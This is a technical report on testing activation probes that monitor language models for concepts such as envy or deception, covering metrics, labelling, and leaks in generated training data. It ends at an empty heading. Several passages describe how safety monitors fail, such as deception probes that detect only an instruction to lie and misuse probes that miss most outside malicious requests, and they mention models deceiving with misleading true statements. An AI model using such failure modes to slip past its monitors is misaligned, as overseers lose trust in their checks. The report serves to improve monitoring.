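# Testing whether a concept probe detects its concept: why a high F1 on generated examples can mislead

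## What a concept probe is and how it is usually tested

A concept probe is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. It uses the numbers the model computes while processing a text to predict whether a concept, such as envy or deception, is present. The probe has no access to the text and does not alter what the model does. Most probes are linear, meaning they do little more than multiply those numbers by weights and add up the results.

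A developer collects texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, runs them through the model, and fits the probe's weights so that the two groups get different scores. The developer then scores texts that weren't used for fitting, and puts the probe into use if it sorts them well enough. The weakness of this check is that the texts used for fitting and checking usually come from the same source, often another language model.

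### From analysis tool to monitor

Researchers first used probes to study models. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words). The name came a year later, in Alain and Bengio's (2016) *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many spots at once. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer measured. An error rate of 0.31 would be poor in a product, but it was good enough for comparing layers, which was Alain and Bengio's aim.

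Probes now also monitor deployed models. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, cites probes for high-stakes conversations, strategic deception and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google has put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive as monitors because they add little cost. The monitored model computes its internal numbers anyway, so only the probe's own arithmetic is extra. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of that arithmetic at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a second language model for a verdict.

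Errors matter differently when a probe is used as a monitor. Belinkov concluded that probing experiments can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, but that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to make. A monitor depends on the absolute claim that the concept is present in each text it flags, and someone may block a user or stop a model because of that claim. Training data is also harder to get. As Checkervarty notes, labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor, so developers nearly always ask a language model to write them.

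### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network. The resulting vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a passage of 100 tokens produces 409,600 numbers at every layer.

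The developer has to pick a layer, and the choice affects the probe's accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on every layer of seven open models. Before the first layer, a token's vector carries information about that token alone, and probes on the last token did about as well as a coin toss. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model.

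A passage has a vector for each token at the chosen layer, but the probe needs only one vector. Many developers use the last token's vector because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only that vector can reflect the whole passage. Others average the vectors of all the tokens. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each vector and then averaging the scores, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. On the short ambition passages that Abdelwahab and colleagues used, the average did better than the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B.

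Call the numbers in the chosen vector h₁, h₂ and so on up to h₄₀₉₆. The probe has one weight for each, plus a constant b, and computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

It then passes z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In a toy example with activations 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, weights 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and a constant of −2.0, z is 0.8 − 0.1 + 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.7, and the sigmoid of 1.7 is about 0.85.

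The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Abdelwahab and colleagues declare the concept present when the score is above 0.5, which corresponds to z above zero. The weights define a flat surface that divides the space of possible activations in two, and the probe classifies every text whose vector falls on one side as containing the concept. A developer who worries more about one kind of error can move the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a separate set of data by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

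Training sets the weights and the constant. They start at arbitrary values, and an optimisation procedure adjusts them step by step to reduce a penalty that grows when a positive example gets a low score or a negative example gets a high one. The formula is the same for every concept, so an envy probe differs from a deception probe only in the values of its weights, which depend entirely on the examples and their labels.

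### The random held-out split

A probe's score on its training examples would be weak evidence that it detects the concept. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one, unless their vectors happen to line up in a special way. A probe that has only memorised its examples will classify them perfectly but fail on new text.

Developers therefore usually pool all the positives and negatives, shuffle them, train the probe on one part and test it on another. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for the final test. Their envy dataset had 15,350 examples, so the test set had about 3,070. The developer then computes a summary score, often F1, on the test examples and accepts the probe if the score reaches a threshold set in advance, such as 0.85.

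### Precision, recall, F1 and the rest

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical envy probe with invented figures as an example. The held-out set has 100 passages that show envy and 100 on unrelated subjects. The probe flags 95 of the envy passages (true positives) and misses 5 (false negatives). It also flags 2 of the unrelated passages (false positives) and does not flag the other 98 (true negatives).

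Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain the concept, and recall is the share of passages containing the concept that the probe flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives an equivalent formula in terms of counts, which is easier to work with. The false positive rate is the share of passages without the concept that the probe flags. The table compares the invented probe with a useless one that flags every passage.

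| Measure | Formula | Invented envy probe | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95/97 = 0.98 | 100/200 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95/100 = 0.95 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 190/197 = 0.96 | 200/300 = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/100 = 0.02 | 100/100 = 1.00 |

The right-hand column matters for reading any pass mark. On a balanced set, a probe that has learned nothing at all can score 0.67, so a pass mark of 0.85 is a good deal closer to worthless than it sounds. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this: if a classifier gives every example the same score, it gets its best expected F1 by calling all of them positive, however rare the positives are. (What that best F1 amounts to does depend on how rare they are.)

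F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a probe makes. A probe that never raises a false alarm but misses half the envy passages has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50, so its F1 is again 0.67, even though its errors are the opposite of the previous probe's. F1 also leaves out true negatives, so it doesn't count the texts without envy that a probe correctly leaves unflagged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) describes it as an estimate of the probability that a random positive ranks before a random negative. A value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative, and 0.5 is chance level. If the probe that flags everything gives every passage the same score, its AUROC is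 only 0.5.

The counts for the invented envy probe limit its AUROC to a range. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair an envy passage with an unrelated one. In 95 × 98 = 9,310 of them, the envy passage is above the threshold and the unrelated one is not, so the order is right. In 5 × 2 = 10 pairs, the reverse is true, so the order is wrong. The other 680 pairs could be in either order, so the AUROC is between 0.931 and 0.999, and the probe looks excellent by any of these measures.

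### What the test leaves open

What the test has established is that the probe separates these positives from these negatives. Envy is one property that would do that, and there may be many others. If the envy passages all describe someone who feels bad and the unrelated ones are about train timetables and soup, then a probe for unhappiness would pass. So might a probe for comparisons between two people, or for the vocabulary that a particular language model falls back on when someone asks it for a story about envy. All of these could produce the same 95 hits and 2 false alarms, and a figure of 0.96 gives no hint as to which of them the training procedure found. (The invented probe also flags 60% of passages about jealousy, resentment and other close relatives of envy, none of which were in the test.)

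Shuffling the examples does not help. It spreads all these properties evenly between the training and test sets, so whatever worked in training will work again in the test. A larger test set of the same kind does not help either, because it would only measure the same ambiguous quantity more precisely.

One common safeguard is the control experiment, which Belinkov describes and credits to Hewitt and Liang. The researcher assigns labels at random and measures how well a probe can still predict them; a high score means that the probe is memorising. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran a similar check. They randomised either the labels or the inputs in the training data, tested on the original examples, and found that accuracy fell to around 50%. This is good evidence that their probes depend on real information in the activations, but it doesn't show which concept the probes detect. If a probe meant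 to detect envy had learned to detect unhappiness instead, its accuracy would also fall to around 50% when its training labels were randomised.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which studies the internal computations behind probe scores, makes the related point that a score shows whether a model encodes a concept but not how. However, a score can show whether the model encodes the concept only if the examples isolated the right concept.

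Abdelwahab and colleagues generated all their examples with one language model and the same prompt, and they acknowledge that test accuracy "may be slightly misleading" as a guide to how the probe would do on truly unseen data. "Slightly" may be fair for their probes, but it would have been badly wrong in at least one other setting. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones and tested them in the usual way, on a held-out 20% of the data. Accuracy was always above 98%. They then tested the probes on HarmBench, a separate collection of malicious requests, and the probes recognised at most 30.5% of them. One probe, on Google's Gemma-3-27b-it, recognised none, though it had scored 99.4% on its held-out examples.

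The design of that experiment probably made the failure worse. The malicious requests in training came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another, so a probe could score well by detecting any consistent difference in phrasing between the two. A developer who generates both kinds of example carefully might do much better, but couldn't tell from the held-out score, which was nearly perfect even for probes that later missed most of what they were supposed to detect.

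## Defining the concept and labelling examples of it

A held-out score measures how often a probe agrees with the labels on its test examples. If many labels are wrong or mark something other than the concept, a probe can score well by reproducing the mistake. Validation therefore starts with a written definition of the concept and a way of applying it to passages, before any probe is trained.

### A definition that settles borderline cases

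Abdelwahab and colleagues needed a definition of envy that several people and a language model would apply in the same way to thousands of passages. They wrote a draft, then asked a language model that hadn't seen the draft for examples with and without envy. Each researcher labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their intuition. When they noticed they were relying on a feature missing from the draft, they added it, and they cut features that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds, they had defined envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, felt by someone who lacks the advantage and wants it or thinks they need it.

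Annotators can still disagree about how to apply this definition. In one positive example, the speaker wants to wear another man's Olympic gold medal in front of a cheering crowd. The text shows the other man's advantage and the speaker's desire for it, but the reader has to infer the discontent, so a strict annotator might well mark envy as absent.

The definition also leaves open whose envy counts and how it has to show. The table applies three possible rules to five invented passages.

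| Case | Passage | Envy is the topic | Someone feels envy | The speaker feels envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described | Priya envied her brother's new house. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Felt by the speaker | I envy my brother's new house. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denied | I don't envy my brother his new house. | Yes | No | No |
| Quoted | My brother wrote, "I envy you your house." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implied | I praised my brother's new kitchen and said nothing on the drive back to my flat. | No | Probably | Probably |

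A probe that followed the topic rule perfectly would get four of the five examples wrong under the speaker rule. Which rule is correct depends on what the probe is for. Someone tagging essays by subject needs the topic rule, while someone watching for unhappy users needs the speaker rule.

A workable rule for the invented envy probe might be that envy is present if a careful reader would conclude that at least one person in the passage, real or fictional, feels it. The word "envy" is neither necessary nor sufficient. Quoted speech counts if the reader has reason to believe it. A denial is accepted unless the passage gives evidence against it, so "I don't envy my brother his house, with its damp and its ridiculous kitchen island" would probably be labelled as envy.

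Denials need examples of their own, because probes can handle negation badly. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model. The training statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and companies, and few contained a negation. The probe at layer 56 was right 82% of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18%, so this one seems to have only partly responded to it. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 57%.

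An envy probe trained only on passages that assert or suggest envy could misclassify "I don't envy him" for the same reason, and a test set without denials wouldn't reveal the error. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use a control that would help here in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They test a statement, its negation, and a version with the meaningless string "ttt" in place of "not". If a probe's score moves as much for "ttt" as for "not", the probe is reacting to the extra word rather than the denial.

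How a developer defines deception can change which of a probe's outputs count as errors. Many deception detectors are truth probes, which developers train to recognise when a model's output is false. Berger (2026) objects in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that this treats deceiving and lying as the same thing. Some of the three open models Berger tested reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false. If a developer defines deception as stating falsehoods, such a statement is a negative example, and a probe that flags it has produced a false positive.

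### What a label can stand for

Suppose a developer asks a language model for a passage showing envy at work and gets this invented one: "Dana read the email about Mark's promotion twice, then offered to organise the party." Calling it positive could mean any of four things:

- The developer requested envy, which is true and on record.
- The text states envy, which is false, since nothing in it names or describes the feeling.
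- A reader would infer envy, which many readers would and some wouldn't.
- The model that the probe monitors represents envy while it processes the passage, which nobody knows.

People can check the first three without looking inside the model. The request is in a log, the words are on the page, and readers can report what they infer. Checking the model's representation would require a measure of its activations that already tracks envy, which is what the probe is supposed to become. Asking the model doesn't help much, because its answer is only more text.

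Labelling examples from their text leaves a gap in the usual case for probes. Abdelwahab and colleagues consider using a language-model judge as the monitor instead. One objection they raise is that a judge has access only to the language and not to what the model is actually processing, for instance when the model is trying to mislead. That objection is about what the model represents, but their own labels come from a judge that reads text. They must be hoping that a probe trained on examples where text and representation agree will keep working where they differ. That may be reasonable, but a held-out set labelled from the text can't test it.

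Abdelwahab and colleagues also call their labels "ground truth", as is common. Strictly, ground truth is whether the concept, as defined, is really present, and a label is an estimate of that. For a request, the label and the ground truth are the same. For what a reader would infer, ground truth is what careful readers would conclude if they applied the definition. They might disagree on the passage about Dana without either side being mistaken. For what the model represents, there is no set of right answers to compare the probe with. Someone who reads that "the probe reached an F1 of 0.96 against ground truth" therefore needs to ask which of the four the labels recorded.

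### When the label records only the instruction

The labels in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), for example, record what kind of answer the model was asked for, though a user of the probe would take them to record how the model behaved. Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model answered every question twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for an honest answer and once with one that asked for a deliberately false answer. Kumar labelled the answers honest or deceptive according to the prompt and trained linear probes on the activations at each answer's last token. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

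The models often failed to lie, though. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these answers in the data and, for two of the models, calculated the AUROC separately for answers that contained the correct answer and those that didn't.

| Model | AUROC where the "deceptive" answer avoided the correct one | AUROC where it contained the correct one |
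|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

In the right-hand column, the honest and the "deceptive" answers were both correct, so a detector of false answers would have had an AUROC near 0.5. These probes did as well as before, so they were detecting that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not it did.

Kumar sorted the answers crudely, by searching each one for the reference answer as a string of characters. "World War II" was therefore labelled a lie when the reference answer was "WWII", and an answer that mentioned the truth only to reject it would have been labelled correct. But these errors can't mean that the probes detect falsehood after all, because nearly all the answers labelled correct would have to be lies.

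It is less clear what the probes did detect. An instruction to deceive might create something like an intention, which is present even when the model fails to carry it out. Or the probes might have detected only which prompt the model received, which is possible because the last token's activations can reflect everything before it, including the system prompt. Kumar thinks the matching scores favour the second, simpler explanation but don't rule out the first. The probes' failures when Kumar changed the style of the answers don't settle the question either.

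Developers can run only the finished passage through the monitored model, without the request that produced it, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did. The request can then influence the probe only through the passage's wording, which is a smaller problem but still a real one.

A detector of deceptive instructions might be useful, and Kumar suggests using such probes to flag models that have been given them. But it would be a poor substitute for a detector of models that deceive without being told to, and a set of lies produced on instruction can't show whether the probes would detect uninstructed deception.

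### Where labels come from

| Source | What the label records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generation request | What the developer asked for | The generator may not have complied |
| One language-model judge | What one model infers from the text | Its mistakes may follow a pattern |
| Two judges who must agree | What both models infer | Hard passages drop out, and shared mistakes stay in |
| Human annotators | What several readers infer | Slow and expensive, with real disagreement on subtle cases |

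Developers often combine these labelling methods. Checkervarty used GPT-4o's labels for test conversations about high-stakes situations. The study's other two concepts were harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each example of these was written to fit a given label, two language-model judges had to agree with that label, and a person checked 30–40% of the results.

A second judge helps more when its mistakes overlap less with the first judge's. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of passages. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of passages and both are wrong on 1%. The developer drops the 18% on which they disagree, and only 1 in 82 of the remaining labels is wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and 10% of the labels are still wrong. However, the passages on which judges disagree are likely to be the subtle ones,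 so dropping them makes the test set easier than the passages the probe will be used on.

With human annotators, it is possible to measure how consistently people apply the definition. The simplest measure is the share of passages on which two people give the same label, but two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

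A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two annotators might agree on 88 of 100 passages. If each labels half the passages as envy, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. If each labels only 10 as envy, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. Raw agreement is 0.88 in both cases, but in the second the annotators agree on only four passages that show envy. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

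Abdelwahab and colleagues had four annotators label 500 passages for envy, marking uncertain ones "borderline". Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.75, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. If about half the passages showed envy, a typical pair of annotators disagreed on one passage in eight. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since annotators who share a flawed definition can apply it consistently.

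Labelling a whole dataset by hand is too expensive, so developers mainly use human labels to check a judge, by counting how often its labels match them. Abdelwahab and colleagues' judge matched the human majority on 93% of envy passages and 98% of ambition passages. They first removed passages on which the annotators were split or unsure, which left 471 of the 500 for envy. If the other 29 have correct answers, the judge's accuracy on all 500 would be between 88% and 93%. The reported accuracy may also be too high because they revised the judge's prompt until it passed 90% on hand-labelled passages, apparently the same ones used to calculate that accuracy. A stricter check would use one set of passages for revising the prompt and another for the final figure, keep the borderline cases, and report missed envy and false alarms separately.

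### What wrong labels do to the score

Label errors of around 10% are therefore realistic, even for careful work. If 10% of labels are wrong and a probe disagrees with 5% of labels, its measured accuracy is 95%, but its true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

Take 1,000 passages, of which 100 have wrong labels, and a probe that disagrees with 50 labels. There are only two possible verdicts on each passage, so the probe is wrong whenever it agrees with a wrong label or disagrees with a right one. In the best case, all 50 disagreements fall on wrong labels. The probe then reproduces the other 50 mistakes and makes none of its own, for an error rate of 5%. In the worst case, all 50 fall on right labels, so the probe reproduces all 100 mistakes and adds 50, for an error rate of 15%. If disagreements are independent of whether the label is right, 10% of them, or 5 passages, fall on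 wrong labels:

| | Label right (900) | Label wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe agrees (950) | 855, probe right | 95, probe wrong |
| Probe disagrees (50) | 45, probe wrong | 5, probe right |

The probe is then wrong on 140 passages, or 14%. In general, the probe's true error rate is a + d − 2x, where a is the share of passages with wrong labels, d is the share where the probe's output differs from the label, and x is the share where both happen.

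That calculation assumes that the probe's disagreements with the labels are independent of the label mistakes. The more natural assumption, that the probe's own errors are independent of the label mistakes, can't hold here. Even a perfect probe would disagree with the 10% of labels that are wrong, so a probe with independent errors would disagree with at least that many. A probe that disagrees with only 5% must be reproducing at least half of the mistakes, and it can do so on new passages only if the mistakes follow a pattern. A bad probe can look better than it is by reproducing patterned mistakes, whereas random mistakes make a good probe look worse.

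The probe that Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on the last layer of Llama-3-8B disagreed with 8% of the labels for ambition. If the judge's 2% error rate on clear passages held for the whole dataset, the same calculation puts the probe's true error rate between 6% and 10%. The invented envy probe disagreed with 7 of 200 labels (3.5%), so a 10% label error rate would put its true error rate between 6.5% and 13.5%.

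Patterned errors are especially likely when the generator and the judge belong to the same model family. Abdelwahab and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. If a model family treats wistful admiration as envy, the generator will write wistful admiration when the developer asks for envy, and the judge will approve it because the two models had similar training. The judge's verdict then matches the request but adds little evidence that the passage shows envy. The probe learns the same boundary and scores well on the held-out set, which contains the same errors. How often this happens would have to be measured, but the human check limits how bad it can be, since people who don't share the model's definition of envy will mark some of those passages as negative. Using a judge from a different family would be a simple further precaution, although models from different developers may still have learned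 from much of the same text.

### Can anything settle what a model represents?

A sceptic might say that a probe meant to detect a model's representations lacks labels because there is no ground truth about what the model represents, even in principle. On this view, activations are numbers that help produce plausible text, and "the model represents envy" is a description people apply to those numbers, which no fact could make right or wrong.

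Much of this objection comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's discussion of belief, which a lie detector would have to read. When asked what it believes, a model may produce an answer that suits its training without drawing on any internal record. People's beliefs also show in what they do (someone who keeps investing in the stock market presumably expects it to rise), but a language model's behaviour consists of text. Everything in a prompt can influence the answer, so no prompt can reveal what the model "really thinks" independently of context. The model's internals also have no obvious meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants whose branches run quite differently inside.

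However, they reject arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and call the question "largely an empirical matter", noting that a system will often need to track the truth to do something else well. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the claim that language models represent the world. They respond to the objections that models only learn to predict the next word and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do.

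*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines belief through behaviour, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under this definition, a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently states the claim or says things that fit with it. Anyone can check this from the model's answers. But the definition is of little use for a lie detector, because a model that told the same lie every time would count as believing it.

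*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For an envy probe, these would roughly mean that the score is right on clear cases, falls when a passage credibly denies envy, works the same way for office stories and sports stories, and reflects information the model uses in what it writes next. A developer can test the first three with labelled passages. Testing use requires altering the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. These tests wouldn't satisfy a determined sceptic, but they turn a question with no obvious test into several that can be tested. An ordinary held-out F1 addresses only the accuracy condition.

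The objection also matters less for envy than for lying. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every representational state is a belief, because beliefs are held to a special standard of correctness, which is truth. A lie detector has to identify a model's beliefs and compare them with its statements. An envy probe can be useful without finding a belief or a feeling, provided its score predicts what careful readers would infer from the passage, which can be tested with labels.

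## Writing positive and negative examples with a language model

Developers rarely have enough real passages to label. If one user message in 1,000 expresses envy, annotators would have to read about five million messages, many of them private, to collect 5,000 positives. Examples of deception are even harder to collect, because a successful lie looks like an honest answer to the annotator. A language model can write thousands of examples of envy or deception in hours. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. They report that generating their full dataset took about three hours.

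Generation also lets the developer ask for two passages that differ only in whether someone feels envy, which real data almost never provides. But the generated text will have other patterns too, and any that appear more often in one class than in the other are label leaks, meaning that they predict the label without being the concept.

### The recipe and its leaks

Most developers follow some version of these steps:

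1. Define the concept.
2. Write one prompt that asks for passages with the concept and another that asks for passages without it.
3. Run both prompts until there are enough passages of each kind.
4. Filter out passages that are mislabelled, repetitive or too easy.
5. Split the rest into training and test sets.

The two prompts are the most obvious source of leaks. If one prompt is for a short scene showing envy and the other is for a passage unrelated to envy, the generator may well write fiction for the first and something like an encyclopaedia entry for the second. A probe that detects fiction instead of envy would then pass the test.

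Language models reuse phrases even when the prompts are well matched, and phrases that are weak clues individually can be a strong clue together. Suppose that passages about envy often mention a forced smile, a tightened jaw or a lingering glance, and that each appears in 40% of positives and 2% of negatives, independently of the others. On a balanced set, a rule that flags any passage containing at least one of them would catch 78% of the positives and 6% of the negatives, for an F1 of 0.85. That would meet a pass mark of 0.85, though the rule only matches three stock gestures. Checkervarty tried to limit repetition by listing 25 openings that the generator had already used and telling it to avoid them. This varies the first few words but doesn't prevent repetition later in the passage.

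The most obvious way for an example to reveal its concept is to name it, and telling the generator not to do this doesn't reliably work. One prompt for generating emotion stories bans the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) discarded 493 of 1,300 texts generated with that prompt, almost all because they named an emotion. Developers therefore need a word filter as well as the instruction, and a filter for "envy" and "jealous" will still miss "begrudge" and "covet".

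Positives can also be too clear-cut. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each passage from 1 to 10 and dropped every passage that it rated 4 to 7 or rated with confidence below 8. This makes the labels more trustworthy. But they filtered their evaluation data the same way, so their main results don't cover conversations with middling stakes, where a monitor is most likely to go wrong. A developer could leave such cases out of training but keep some for testing.

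If the negative examples are about different topics from the positive ones, a probe can score well by detecting the topic instead of the concept. The best fix is to use the same topics for both classes. In most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies and instruction-following, each user message appears twice, once with a positive reply and once with a negative one. A probe that responded only to the topic would give both versions the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

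Length and tone need the same treatment. Showing that a character is envious often takes an extra clause, so positives may be longer than negatives. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of 15 existing text datasets, measured how well six surface features predicted the labels. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, the AUROC was 0.973, mainly because word count differed between the labels. Length also varies with the generator. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used similar prompts to get emotion stories from two small models, and the stories averaged about 215 words from one and 144 from the other. If a developer took positives from the first and negatives from the second, a probe could score well by estimating length.

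The same risk arises when a developer combines generated positives with negatives copied from websites, because typography and formatting then reveal each example's source. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that a probe's AUROC on a caption dataset fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after the researchers presented both classes in the same way. They now treat any near-perfect score as a sign of a leak.

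The invented examples below show three leaks and possible repairs.

| Leak | Version | Envy present | Envy absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept, unrelated topic | Leaky | Tom burned with envy as Leah unwrapped the watch. | The 8:15 to Leeds leaves from platform four. |
| | Repaired | Tom saw Leah unwrap the watch and pulled his sleeve down over his own. | Tom saw Leah unwrap the watch and helped her fasten the strap. |
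| Unhappiness | Leaky | Nadia's smile faded as Ben described his promotion. | Nadia laughed as Ben described his holiday. |
| | Repaired | Nadia heard about Ben's promotion and wondered why nobody had asked her to apply. | Nadia heard about Ben's promotion and wondered how she would cope without him. |
| No mild cases | Leaky | I can't sleep for thinking about my sister's house. It should be mine. | I slept well at my sister's house. |
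| | Repaired | My sister's house is lovely, and I drove home feeling a bit flat about ours. | My sister's house is lovely, and I drove home full of ideas for ours. |

A repaired pair may still contain leaks. If every envious character in the dataset hides a sleeve or wonders why nobody asked them, those details become new stock phrases, so the repairs have to vary across the whole dataset.

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words. So they asked first for a varied list of situations, and then for messages about each situation in four languages, four lengths (from about 20 to about 200 words), four tones and four styles. One of the low-stakes examples is a furious complaint about an argument over where to have dinner, so anger alone doesn't reveal the label. They also trained a simple classifier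 on word counts and removed messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" influenced its output too much.

It isn't clear how much that last step helps. Checkervarty applied a similar filter to 43 generated sets and found that the resulting probes' AUROC on data from other sources changed by an average of −0.0001, with an uncertainty of 0.0024. Removing the worst passages may leave many weaker clues in place, or the probes may not have relied much on those words. A developer shouldn't assume a word filter has fixed the problem.

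The number of examples a probe needs depends largely on how well training on one kind of text prepares it for the concept's other kinds. But generating more examples doesn't solve the problem either, and it can make a leaky dataset worse. Checkervarty trained probes to detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction, using conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a general prompt. The probes' average AUROC on outside data fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590, possibly because the larger set let them fit Llama's habits more closely. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the conversations, the average rose from 0.592 to 0.789.

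### How Abdelwahab and colleagues built their datasets

Abdelwahab and colleagues designed their method to limit label leaks, mainly by writing each positive and its matching negative from the same template. The templates came from passages of one to three consecutive sentences in English books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. GPT-4o removed passages that were incoherent, contained stray words or numbers, or weren't mainly about people. That left 30,000 templates, which they can reuse for any concept.

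GPT-4o then wrote a positive and a negative example for each template, in response to separate prompts. Both prompts included the concept's definition and an instruction to copy the template's order of subjects and verbs but change the meaning. One template begins "That's exactly what Drake said when I spoke to him about it last night." In the positive example for envy, the speaker mentions a bonus to Cassandra and can't understand why managers always favour her opinions. In the negative example, the speaker discusses a budget with Maria and is glad that they agree.

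Abdelwahab and colleagues varied the subject matter by changing the setting every five examples, rotating through eleven settings such as the workplace, sports, politics, music and social media. They generated 50 pairs, read them and adjusted the wording of the prompts, until the examples consistently followed the templates.

They first checked a GPT-4o judge against at least 360 hand-labelled passages for each concept, then used it to relabel every example in case GPT-4o had not written what they asked for. They kept a pair only if the judge gave its two members opposite labels. Each template therefore contributes one positive and one negative, so the classes are balanced and the template can't predict the label. They also dropped any pair in which either example contained a word built on certain stems, which for envy were "env" and "jealous".

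| Concept | Examples kept | Passages used to check the judge | Annotators | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 4 | 98% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 1 | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 1 | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 4 | 93% |

The templates deal with sentence structure, but other leaks probably remain. The positive prompt requires the concept to be "obvious in the context", while the negative prompt requires text irrelevant to the concept, "not even showing the opposite", so mild envy and credible denials of envy are probably rare in both classes. In the five envy pairs that Abdelwahab and colleagues print in an appendix, four of the positives show someone unhappy or dissatisfied, and none of the negatives does. Two of the positives contain "discontent", a word taken from the definition in the prompt. In two of the five ambition pairs, each positive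 is about a start-up, while the negatives are about a gallery visitor and a woman sorting family albums.

A handful of printed pairs can't show how common these patterns are in datasets of this size. But a probe can use patterns like these, and a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy from averaged token vectors that carry no context.

Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They read samples to see whether the examples followed their templates but didn't check systematically, and they say that subtler patterns may still reveal the label. For the same reason, they warn that test accuracy may mislead, because the training and test examples may share one distribution despite the varied templates and settings.

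### Random and grouped splits

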